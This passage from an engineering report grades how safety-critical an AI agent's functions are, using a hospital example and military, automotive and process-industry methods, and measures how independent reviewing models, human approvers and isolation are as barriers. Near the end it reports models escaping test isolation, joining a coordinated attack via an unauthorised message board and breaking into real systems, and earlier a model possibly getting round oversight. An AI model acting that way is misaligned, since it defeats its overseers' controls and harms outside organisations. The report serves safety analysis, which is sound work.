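They also wanted a criticality analysis, meaning an assessment of how dangerous a failure would be and how much rigour the developer therefore needs to apply. Their reason was that a system whose failure could kill someone demands much stronger evidence than one whose failure is a nuisance. Without such an analysis, a reader can find the evidence impressive and still not know whether it is enough. DeepMind had not provided one, so the reviewers made their own. They rated three things that car makers use to set automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs):

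| | What it means | The reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | High, because DeepMind's own subject was severe harm |
| Exposure | How often a failure could find people in its way | Possibly high, if Google uses the model widely in products such as Search, Android and Chrome |
| Controllability | Whether people could still avoid the harm | Uncertain, because the model might get round oversight |

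The reviewers concluded that the combination "points toward high criticality". That seems fair, but only the severity rating is firm. Exposure depends on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", which could be a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. In the car industry's scheme, a function reaches the top level only if it has the worst rating on all three factors, and each step down on one factor lowers the level by one. DeepMind could settle at least the exposure rating, which is a good argument for having the developer publish the analysis.

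The ASIL method also counts one kind of barrier early, because it considers controllability. If a driver would have time to brake, a car function gets a lower rating before anyone has designed a safety mechanism. Car makers leave out only the safety mechanisms inside the system they are rating, so the method is a compromise between rating the harm alone and crediting everything that might prevent it.

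The review's best support for putting harm first is its finding that DeepMind gave little evidence for a barrier it relies on. DeepMind's argument rests partly on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be exceptionally stealthy to cause it. This treats oversight as a barrier, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, case studies or data showing that it works, only a short comparison with human employees.

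Before that, they had looked for counterexamples and found cases in which ordinary oversight had failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both accidents, a single bad change got through the ordinary controls without any stealth.

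Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike case clearly qualifies. One case is enough to refute a general claim that such harm cannot happen, but DeepMind could reply that its controls are stricter than CrowdStrike's were. DeepMind would then have to show that they are, which is what people who classify functions by possible harm first ask of anyone who relies on a barrier.

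### Whether every function becomes critical

The main objection to this view is that it makes nearly every function critical. In the hospital agent, all six functions qualify. F1 to F4 can each cause a wrong dose or pass one on to the patient. F5 qualifies by its purpose, and F6 qualifies because a discharge letter that leaves out a blood thinner could lead to a stroke. The classification therefore doesn't help an engineer decide where to concentrate the work.

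Lawmakers had a similar worry about the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the July amendment that the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. They therefore tied safety functions to the provider's intended purpose and stated that a system doesn't perform a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. This helps the maker of a harmless optimiser but changes little for a component that can hurt someone, which still qualifies as a safety component because its failure would be dangerous.

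Defenders of the view reply that a severity threshold and attention to intended use will restore the distinction between safety-critical functions and others. A threshold of death or serious injury does exclude many ordinary agent tasks, such as booking rooms, ordering stationery and sorting email. The Commission likewise expects most AI in washing machines, televisions and thermostats to fall outside its definition, though a thermostat or smart door lock may be covered if children or other vulnerable people use it.

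But the threshold removes none of the hospital agent's six functions, because each could contribute to a death. On this view, the engineer may not yet exclude F6 on the ground that the patient, the family doctor and the dispensing pharmacist would all have to overlook the missing medicine, since those people are barriers.

Intended use does more to limit the possible harm, provided that the use is narrow and something enforces it. If the medication system inserts the list of medicines into the letter and the agent writes only the text around it, F6 can no longer leave a medicine out. Similarly, an agent with no connection to the pumps can't set a wrong rate, whatever its instructions contain.

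Relying on intended use is much harder when a vendor sells a general-purpose agent. If the vendor presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A hospital could also take on the provider's duties if it changed an agent's intended purpose in a way that made the agent high-risk. Connecting an office assistant to infusion pumps might well do that.

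Under the AI Act, a safety component makes a system high-risk only if the product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment, which normally means that an outside body checks it before sale. EU product laws generally reserve this assessment for complex or riskier products. An engineer who borrows only the Act's definition of a safety component leaves out this condition and so covers far more than the law does.

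The objection is therefore strong for an agent with dangerous tools and fairly weak for one that mostly does office work. It also doesn't show that the hospital's six labels are wrong, since all six functions can contribute to a death. But the hospital still has to decide which function to work on first, and yes-or-no labels don't show how much time there is to catch an error. A wrong pump rate may harm a patient within minutes, while a family doctor may have days to notice a missing medicine.

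## The view that criticality is a matter of degree, set by control, time and reversibility

Some engineers grade functions on a scale because a yes-or-no label doesn't show how much time there is to catch an error. They consider how bad the harm could be, how much control the function has, how much time people have to step in, and whether anyone can undo the result.

A yes-or-no test deals badly with barriers that work fairly well. It must either count them, so that one mediocre barrier can turn a critical function into a safety-related one, or ignore them, so that even an excellent barrier changes nothing. A scale can give partial credit for partial protection. It also gives developers a reason to improve a design, because a vendor that makes a nurse confirm every pump rate may earn a lighter classification for F4, even though a wrong rate could still kill someone. However, somebody has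 to choose the grade, and two competent people may choose differently.

### The military's five control categories

The US military's MIL-STD-882E contains the most detailed of these scales. In place of a failure probability, it uses the software's degree of control over hardware. The Department of Defense defines five software control categories:

| Category | What the software does | Example in a hospital |
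|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention | Sets a pump rate that no person or device checks |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Runs an incubator's heater, which has a separate thermal cut-out |
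| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant independent protection in both cases | Proposes a pump rate that a nurse must confirm and that two separate devices check |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety information to an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident | Charts last month's pump rates for a staff meeting |
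| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing dangerous and supplies no safety information | Books a meeting room |

The word "predetermined" means that a nurse who happens to walk past and notices a wrong rate doesn't move F4 out of category 1, because nobody planned for the nurse to be there. The European railway guide excludes luck for the same reason.

Time is the main difference between categories 1 and 2, but the standard is carelessly worded on this point. Its note on category 2 displays includes the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for the operator to respond. Read literally, this means the operator has too little time or only just enough, which is presumably the opposite of the intended meaning.

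The engineer then combines the control category with the severity of the possible accident. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cost someone a day's work or more, and negligible ones do less than that. The matrix in the standard gives each combination a software criticality index, which fixes the level of rigour:

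| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 1 requires the most work and index 5 requires none. Under the armed services' JS-SSA guide, engineers use the severity before any mitigation. They consider what happens if the function doesn't act, or acts wrongly, out of sequence or at the wrong time, and then take the worst result. The military scale therefore treats severity as the harm-first view does, but barriers can still affect the index through the control category.

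Barriers lower a program's rating less on the military scale than under the medical software standard, where good outside controls can move a dangerous program from the highest class to the lowest. On the military scale, software that controls dangerous hardware and could kill someone gets index 2 at best.

More surprisingly, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1 when someone could die. Time to intervene was the main reason for having a scale, yet it doesn't change the required work in these cases, where it matters most. It does change the work in the "critical" column, where a function that leaves time to intervene drops from index 1 to index 2.

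Reversibility also affects severity under the standard's definitions, but only for environmental damage. The definitions put a $10 million loss in the same class as a death, which could make some financial software "catastrophic". But the standard defines monetary loss as the cost of repairs, clean-up, injuries, liabilities and fines, so a payment to the wrong supplier might not count.

This matrix comes from the 2012 edition. The department issued an amended version, Change 1, in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists that version as the most current. DeLuca and Vega reported in a Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024), that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would draft a revision F only if the group recommended one and a standardisation council approved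 it. Change 1 was still in use on 1 May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in new safety rules for a test centre, which keep the five categories and label them A to E.

### Two methods for choosing a category

The armed services' guide calls an accurate choice of category "imperative" but gives no method for choosing. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, proposed a method using fault trees. The engineer assumes that the software always fails, then calculates the probability of an accident. If the software fails with probability s, and two independent barriers miss the failure with probabilities b₁ and b₂, the probability of an accident is s × b₁ × b₂. Setting s to 1 leaves b₁ × b₂, which measures how well the barriers prevent an accident when the software fails.

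With no barriers, the probability of an accident equals the software's failure probability, and the function belongs in category 1. Smith suggests category 2 for results between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸, and category 3 for results between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹². For results between 10⁻³ and 1, the engineer must judge whether category 1 or 2 applies. Categories 4 and 5 need no fault tree, because Smith takes their definitions to mean that a software failure causes no accident.

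These ranges depend on nominal figures. Smith assumes that a hardware protection fails once in 10,000 times and an operator once in 1,000. The Department of the Air Force puts the rate of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, so Smith's error rate for an operator is the lowest in that range. If the hospital's pharmacist misses one wrong order in 100, the result for F3 by day is 0.01, which falls in the range where the method gives no answer.

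The method also doesn't separate categories 2 and 3 well. Smith's examples for each category include a case with two hardware protections, and the probability of an accident is 10⁻⁸ in both cases. The categories differ in whether someone else must complete the command or only has time to stop it, and the probabilities in a fault tree don't show that.

Smith tried the method on a more realistic example by building a tree for an invented launching system. With the software set to fail every time, the probability of an accidental launch was about one in a million, which suggested category 2. Reducing the software's failure probability to 0.1 lowered the result by a factor of about 270,000. A tenfold change can have such a large effect only if the tree multiplies the probabilities of some five or six software failures as though they were independent. In an agent whose functions all run on one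 model, a single misreading could cause several of those failures together. Setting the probability to 1 avoids assuming independence, which is a good reason to keep that setting for agents.

Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, assign categories from the system's structure, without needing probabilities. They first put each top-level function in category 1, the most autonomous. They then split it into smaller functions, which inherit that category unless their design fits a less autonomous one. A small function that serves several larger ones takes the strictest category that any of them gives it. Finally, they work back up and may move a larger function to a less autonomous category if all its parts have less control.

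They apply this to three braking functions in a car. Adaptive cruise control, which slows the car on a motorway, goes in category 2 because the driver has to keep watching the road and can brake. Automatic emergency braking goes in category 1 because it acts when the driver hasn't, and nothing else would then stop the car. Emergency brake assist goes in category 3 because it only strengthens braking the driver has already begun. All three use the same brakes and could be involved in the same kind of collision, so a yes-or-no test based on possible harm would give them the same label.

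The rule for shared functions is useful for an agent. F1 supplies patient data for both the pump rate and the discharge letter, so it takes the category of the pump rate. A vendor can't test record-reading lightly just because it mostly serves letters.

### Machine learning and the highest index

Engineers working for the US Navy saw early that machine learning didn't fit this scheme. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a 2021 paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Nagy and Sivapragasam pointed out that index 1 requires code-level analysis, which engineers can't do on a trained neural network with existing methods. Testing every possible input would take far too long, even for small systems.

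Nagy and Sivapragasam's test case was an invented system in which two robots carry hazardous packages through a town. An image-recognition network guides each robot over the last stretch to the recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident. If the network acts alone, it needs index 1, and its developers can't do all the work that index requires. They therefore advised developers to reduce the software's control to category 3, which lowers the index to 2.

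This is sensible design advice, because the added protection can stop real accidents. It is less convincing as a way of meeting the standard, because Index 2 still requires an analysis of the software's design. The paper left open, among other questions, what such an analysis means when even the developer only partly understands the network.

By 2022, Nagy was leading a joint effort to set an appropriate level of rigour for AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense's guide to testing such systems, *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), warns that results from particular tests are hard to generalise when models are opaque and sensitive to small changes in input. It advises bringing testers in while developers are still building the model. The department's web page *System Safety Engineering* calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further because of AI and autonomous systems. The control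 categories remain in place, however, and developers of a language-model agent face much the same difficulty as the robot designers did. If a function needs index 1, they can't do the required analysis, so they must redesign the function or someone must formally accept a high risk.

### Scales made for AI agents

The military categories concern software that controls hardware, but most AI agents work with records, messages and accounts. The Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three factors that suit this work better. These factors determine how closely an automatic monitor should watch an agent, so that the monitor can stop the agent or call a person when something goes wrong.

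The first factor is the stakes, which are high if an agent handles sensitive data or affects someone's health, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text. The second is reversibility. Paying money, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. The last is affordances, or what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools, plans at length and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a predefined workflow.

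Reversibility is a natural criterion for software, since a developer can often restore an old file or cancel a booking. But the Partnership's examples concern reversing the action, and safety depends on whether someone can undo the harm. A nurse can change a pump's rate back in seconds but can't take the drug out of the patient. Nobody can unsend a needless alert from F5, yet the only harm may be a short walk for a nurse. An engineer who uses this factor should apply it to the harm, even if the action's reversibility is easier to look up.

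In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate the severity of agent failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how autonomous the agent is when it fails, and whether anyone could detect the failure before harm occurs. Each rating therefore combines control, reversibility and the chance to step in. They call their ratings illustrative and say that nobody has validated them as risk scores.

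The examples suggest that the caution is justified. Syed and colleagues rate five of 12 failures critical and the other seven high, so the ratings hardly separate them, though they did choose typical high-stakes situations. They rate an agent that sends spam to get more replies as critical, and one that deletes active files because their names contain "old" as only high, although many companies would prefer the spam to the deletion.

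They also sort uses of agents into four risk tiers. They put healthcare in the critical tier because of irreversible harm, and drafting that a person reviews in the low tier because the results are easy to verify. F6 drafts a letter in a hospital, so it belongs in both tiers.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC instead classify AI by how it relates to a safety function. Their 2024 technical report, TR 5469, assigns usage level A to AI that forms part of a safety function in operation, and level B to AI that engineers use only to develop one. Level C AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often. Level D is for AI that developers have separated from the safety function well enough to have no effect on it. The report subdivides levels A and B by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. ISO and IEC have since begun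 work on a successor, TS 22440.

F5 is at level A because it raises alarms, and F4 is at level C because any excessive rate triggers the pump's limit. F4 therefore seems to rank below F5, although a wrong rate can injure a patient directly. The levels describe the AI's role, not the severity of its failure, so an engineer who uses them also needs a measure of severity.

### Grading the pump rate and the discharge letter

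F4 and F6 can both contribute to a death, so both are in the catastrophic column of the military matrix. The other factors separate them:

| | F4: changes a pump's rate | F6: drafts the discharge letter |
|---|---|---|
| Control category | 1 | 3, if the hospital has planned independent checks |
| Software criticality index | 1 | 2 |
| Stakes | High | High because of the patient's health, though summarising is a low-stakes task |
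| Reversibility | The rate is reversible, but the dose already given is not | Reversible until the letter goes out |
| Affordances | Those of the whole agent | Those of the whole agent |

F4 directly controls hardware. The pump rejects rates above its maximum, which would put tenfold errors in category 2, but no planned check stops a wrong rate below the maximum. F5 might raise an alarm when the patient's blood pressure falls, but it runs on the same model, so it isn't an independent mechanism. The engineer has to classify F4 by its worst failure, which gives category 1.

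The hospital could move F4 towards category 3 by having a nurse confirm each new rate and by using pumps that set their limits from the patient's weight. Neither measure stops an old rate from continuing after a doctor has cut the dose. To guard against that failure, the doctor's order would have to trigger a reminder that doesn't pass through the agent.

F6 is harder to place because it produces a letter and controls no hardware. Category 4 doesn't fit, because it applies only when nobody needs to act to avoid an accident, and here somebody has to notice the missing medicine. Category 3 covers information for critical decisions if there are several independent protections. These could be a doctor who checks the draft against the drug chart and a pharmacist who separately checks the medicines before the patient leaves. If the hospital has planned no such checks, the cautious choice is category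 2, which brings F6 back to index 1.

On the Partnership's scale, the letter is reversible while it is a draft and irreversible once the hospital sends it. The hospital can therefore keep F6 reversible by letting the agent save letters but not send them. The two functions have the same affordances, because affordances belong to the agent as a whole. Their affordances would differ only if the hospital ran the letter-writing separately with fewer tools.

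The scale thus gives a reason to work on F4 first, provided that the checks on the letter are real.

### Whether the grades are more than opinions

A fair objection is that a grid of numbers can make guesses look like measurements. F6 gets index 1, 2 or 3 depending on how an engineer reads the definitions of three categories. Organisations can also alter the scale. The Air Force test centre treats software risks that the standard calls "serious" as high risks, so a shortfall in testing needs approval from a more senior commander than the centre's general rules for serious risks, read literally, would require.

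Even people who write the rules can find them hard to apply. Tran and colleagues put brake control in category 2 for adaptive cruise control, because the driver can brake if the software fails. They then reuse that rating for emergency braking, where they don't count on the driver. By their own rules, brake control should inherit category 1 from emergency braking and keep that category wherever the car uses it.

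But this mistake is visible because they recorded the reason for each rating. If they had called all three functions safety-critical, or rated them without explanation, a reader would have had nothing to check. Every function also starts in category 1, and the developer has to justify any lower rating, so an unresolved disagreement leaves the stricter rating in place. Yes-or-no tests depend on judgement too, since somebody has to decide which barriers are effective or which accidents are plausible.

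The objection is stronger for reversibility, because developers often assume, without having tried, that they can undo a failure. An engineer can instead compare the time it takes someone to notice the failure (D) plus the time to undo it (U) with the time until it causes serious harm (H). The failure is reversible in practice only if D + U is less than H.

Suppose F4 sets a pump to 13.2 millilitres an hour when the patient needs 6, and 3 extra millilitres are dangerous. The patient receives 7.2 extra millilitres an hour, so H is 25 minutes. If a nurse needs 5 minutes to reach the pump and correct it, someone has to notice the error within 20 minutes. If nurses check each pump once an hour, and the error is equally likely at any moment between checks, they will notice in time in a third of cases. If they check every 15 minutes and never overlook a wrong rate, they will always notice in time.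 The same failure is therefore usually irreversible on a ward with hourly checks and reversible on a ward with 15-minute checks.

The hospital can measure D and U by setting wrong rates on pumps in a training room and timing the staff, though people who know they are in a drill will probably be quicker than usual. H is harder to establish because it varies between patients, and the engineer should use the value for the most vulnerable patient the agent will treat. Until somebody has these figures, it is safer to classify the failure as irreversible.

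For F6 there may be no safe interval once the letter has gone out. A patient who stops taking a blood thinner could have a stroke on any day afterwards, so a doctor who corrects the letter after a week ends the danger but can't undo a stroke that has already happened. The patient is at added risk throughout the time the family doctor has to notice the error, so that time justifies a lighter grade than F4's only to the extent that the risk is small.

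## What counts as an independent barrier for an AI agent

The argument over whether to count barriers matters only if some of an agent's protections qualify as independent barriers. If hardly any do, the railway test and the harm-first test will pick out nearly the same functions. Chemical engineers regularly have to decide which protections qualify. A tank of flammable liquid may have an alarm, an automatic shut-off, a relief valve and a wall around it, and they must decide how many of these to count as independent barriers.

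### The process industry's criteria

Chemical engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis. The process-safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published a book on it in 2001. Engineers take one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a stuck level gauge and an overflowing tank. They estimate how often the cause occurs and work out which safeguards would keep it from leading to the consequence.

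The Petro Solutions, an engineering website, gives three conditions for a safeguard to count as an independent protection layer, the industry's term for an independent barrier. It must prevent the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of the event that started the trouble and of any other barrier the engineer has already counted. Someone must also be able to validate how well it works. The railway guide's conditions are similar, but the chemical engineers' method is based on a measured or estimated failure probability for each barrier.

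The last condition requires more than a single successful test. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says that the design must allow periodic checks and that working systems for testing and maintaining the barrier must be in place. The institute's process-safety centre also calls for a review of each change to a barrier and control over who can make changes. Both matter especially for agents, because a vendor can replace a reviewing model overnight and an agent with broad permissions might be able to change its own limits.

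The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a barrier doesn't work when it is needed. Teaching slides from Purdue University show engineers multiplying these probabilities, because an accident happens only if every barrier fails. Suppose F4, which sets pump rates, requests a rate above the pump's maximum ten times a year, and the maximum fails to block one such request in 1,000. A dangerous rate then gets through once in 100 years, or once in 1,000 years if a nurse also confirms each rate and misses one error in ten.

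The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If they don't, Primatech allows only one of them to be counted, and the cautious choice is the one that fails most often. An engineer who doubted that the nurse and the pump were independent would count only the nurse and expect a dangerous rate to get through once a year.

### The agent's instructions and a second model

A vendor can train a model to question large doses and instruct it to check every weight twice. Both measures probably prevent some errors, but they are part of the function whose failure the engineer is assessing. If the model has mistaken 132 pounds for 132 kilograms, it will reach the same number when it follows the instruction to check again. Training and instructions make the initial error less frequent, so an engineer who also credited them as a barrier would count the same benefit twice.

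A second model is at least a separate program. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous error in one case in 100 and the reviewing model misjudges one case in 100. If they err independently, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. But some cases will probably defeat both models, for instance because the wording of a record misleads them in the same way. If each model fails with probability p, and they share a fraction β of their failures, then

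joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp covers shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.2, the result is 0.002 + 0.000064 = 0.002064, or about once in 485 cases.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both fail together | Chance that the reviewer misses an error by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 10,000 cases | 1% |
| 1% | Once in about 5,050 | 2% |
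| 5% | Once in about 1,690 | 6% |
| 20% | Once in about 485 | 21% |
| 50% | Once in about 199 | 50% |

If the models share just one failure in 100, joint failures are nearly twice as common as they would be if the models failed independently. If they share 20 per cent of failures, the reviewer and the agent would still fail together once in 500 cases even if the reviewer made no other mistakes. The hospital would therefore gain much more from a reviewer with different weaknesses than from eliminating those other mistakes.

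To estimate β, the hospital needs a collection of the agent's real errors. If the agent makes one error in every 100 cases, the hospital would have to examine about 10,000 cases to find 100 errors.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to measure how much models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

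Models from the same company had more errors in common, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different vendor. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers controlled for company. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore be less independent than a buyer would expect.

The 60 per cent figure isn't β, because it doesn't show how often the reviewer is wrong when the agent is wrong. Suppose the reviewer works out its own answer and blocks the agent if the two differ. If the reviewer is wrong in half of the cases the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those, it lets through 30 per cent of the agent's errors. The figure of one half is a guess, though a case that's hard for one model is often hard for another.

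*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the figure a hospital needs. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one of them is wrong. For four example pairs tested on difficult science questions, this rate ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. A reviewer from the worst pair would repeat at least 46 per cent of the agent's errors. A reviewer from the best pair would repeat at most about 4 per cent, if the two models were equally accurate. The 20 per cent in the worked example is well inside that range, and a hospital can't know its own pair's rate without measuring it.

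More reviewers may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right three times in four and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The real models did worse because they tended to get the same questions wrong. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

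On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A hospital could therefore catch more errors by stopping the agent whenever any reviewer disagreed, but it would also stop many correct orders.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot unsafe or questionable tool calls before they ran, a task closer to the reviewer's job than answering exam questions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, caught 96 per cent of them in one set of tests, 60 per cent in another and all of them in a third, where it also flagged about 62 per cent of the safe calls. A model that the researchers had trained for the task caught between 89 and 97 per cent. These tests used malicious requests and planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about how well models catch honest mistakes such as a misread weight. Detection rates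 varied too much for an engineer to apply one failure probability to every use of a reviewing model.

The hospital's reviewer also relies on the same data that the agent has read, and changing vendors would not fix that weakness. If the weight arrives as 132 with no unit, even a flawless reviewer may approve a correct calculation based on the wrong weight. For such failures, β is close to 1. The reviewer would need its own source, such as a weight that a nurse enters directly from the bed scales.

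### People who approve the agent's requests

A person doesn't share a language model's quirks, and many agents have a person somewhere in the process. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. About 73 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67 per cent of calls) than in the simplest (87 per cent). About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible.

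These figures show that safeguards are common, but not that they work. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons. Anthropic also studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so many were still watching. But an interruption often comes after the agent has acted, which is usually acceptable when it is drafting a program but may be too late when it is administering a drug.

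Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more direct measurement. The company reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, but this is weak evidence because most requests are harmless. It therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the testers didn't know that.

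Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command, so as a barrier they had a probability of failure on demand of 0.86. They rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that checks each tool call, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the people caught only six of those, so 110 got past both. If their misses had been independent, about 100 would have got past both. The people's misses were therefore almost independent of the classifier's, but the people added very little to the classifier because they rarely caught anything.

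Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own code at risk and may have been less careful than usual. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of confirming requests, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. The 89 per cent figure may also overstate the classifier's reliability. The experimenters inserted the dangerous commands, so the test didn't measure how often the classifier would miss Claude's own errors.

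Pharmacists train for years to check prescriptions and do it as their main job, so the 13.6 per cent should not be applied to them. But how the hospital asks for approval probably matters. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. At 20 orders an hour, a pharmacist would reach the fiftieth order after two and a half hours. If the hospital spreads its planted wrong orders over the whole shift, it can find out whether vigilance drops by then.

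Pharmacists also need information that doesn't come from the agent. If the order screen shows only the dose and the weight the agent used, the dose will seem right even if that weight is wrong. The screen should show the recorded weight with its unit, and preferably earlier weights too, so that the pharmacist can notice if a patient's weight appears to have doubled.

### Limits enforced outside the model

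The pump's maximum rate is a fixed rule in a separate device. A hospital can set similar rules elsewhere, for instance by giving the agent a login that can read laboratory results but not change them. These rules don't depend on the agent's reasoning, so they still apply when the agent gives a plausible explanation for a wrong dose.

This fits the usual advice on common-cause failures. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends diverse technology, physical separation, and independent utilities and maintenance. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) argues that engineers should treat AI as a dependent source of failure and put a conventional, predictable safety system alongside it. The paper reports no measurements, but the arithmetic of shared failures supports its advice.

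These limits are also the easiest of the five protections to validate. In one night, a technician can send a pump thousands of rates above its maximum and count how many it accepts. If the test resembles real use, about 3,000 rejections in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the pump accepts fewer than one in 1,000 such rates. Updating the agent's model doesn't invalidate the result, but updating the pump's software might.

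A limit stops only what its rule describes, and people tend to loosen rules that get in their way. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything, so the permission system was almost no barrier for the users who had them.

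The agent must also be unable to change the limit. The pump's maximum depends on the drug, so if the agent could tell the pump which drug was in the bag, it could choose its own maximum. A nurse should therefore select the drug at the pump, and F4 should be able to send only a rate.

### Isolation from live systems

Isolation means running an agent where it can't reach anything that matters. The hospital could test a new version on fictitious records and simulated pumps, and if the separation were complete, no error could hurt a patient. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed cases where the isolation they relied on had failed or never existed.

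OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a failure during internal tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the isolation, but the models found previously unknown flaws. The automatic reviewers and monitors that the company uses elsewhere weren't running on these tests, so containing the models depended mostly on isolation.

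Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, used an unauthorised message board, and that 700 joined the attack. The sandboxes relied on a shared service, and weaknesses in it undermined the separation between all of them. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the 1,200 sandboxes would wrongly treat them as independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of an agent and a reviewer that think alike.

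The investigators did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the evidence on that point is the company's own account. OpenAI admits that it had early warnings. One of its teams noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious the problem was, and the tests resumed. Under the process industry's criteria, the isolation should have stopped counting as a barrier in May until someone validated it again.

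The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models didn't have to defeat the isolation because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that ran the environment had noticed. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth, from January.

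In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a model had an open connection and used it to attack a real system. That rate is not the isolation's probability of failure on demand, which was 1 in the environments where the incidents happened because the isolation was missing there.

The misunderstanding about the connection also weakened another protection, the models' training. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Their training might still have stopped them, but only one of the three models stopped after recognising that its target was real, and it had already broken in by then. This was a common-cause failure, because the same false assumption left the connection open and misled the models about what they were attacking.

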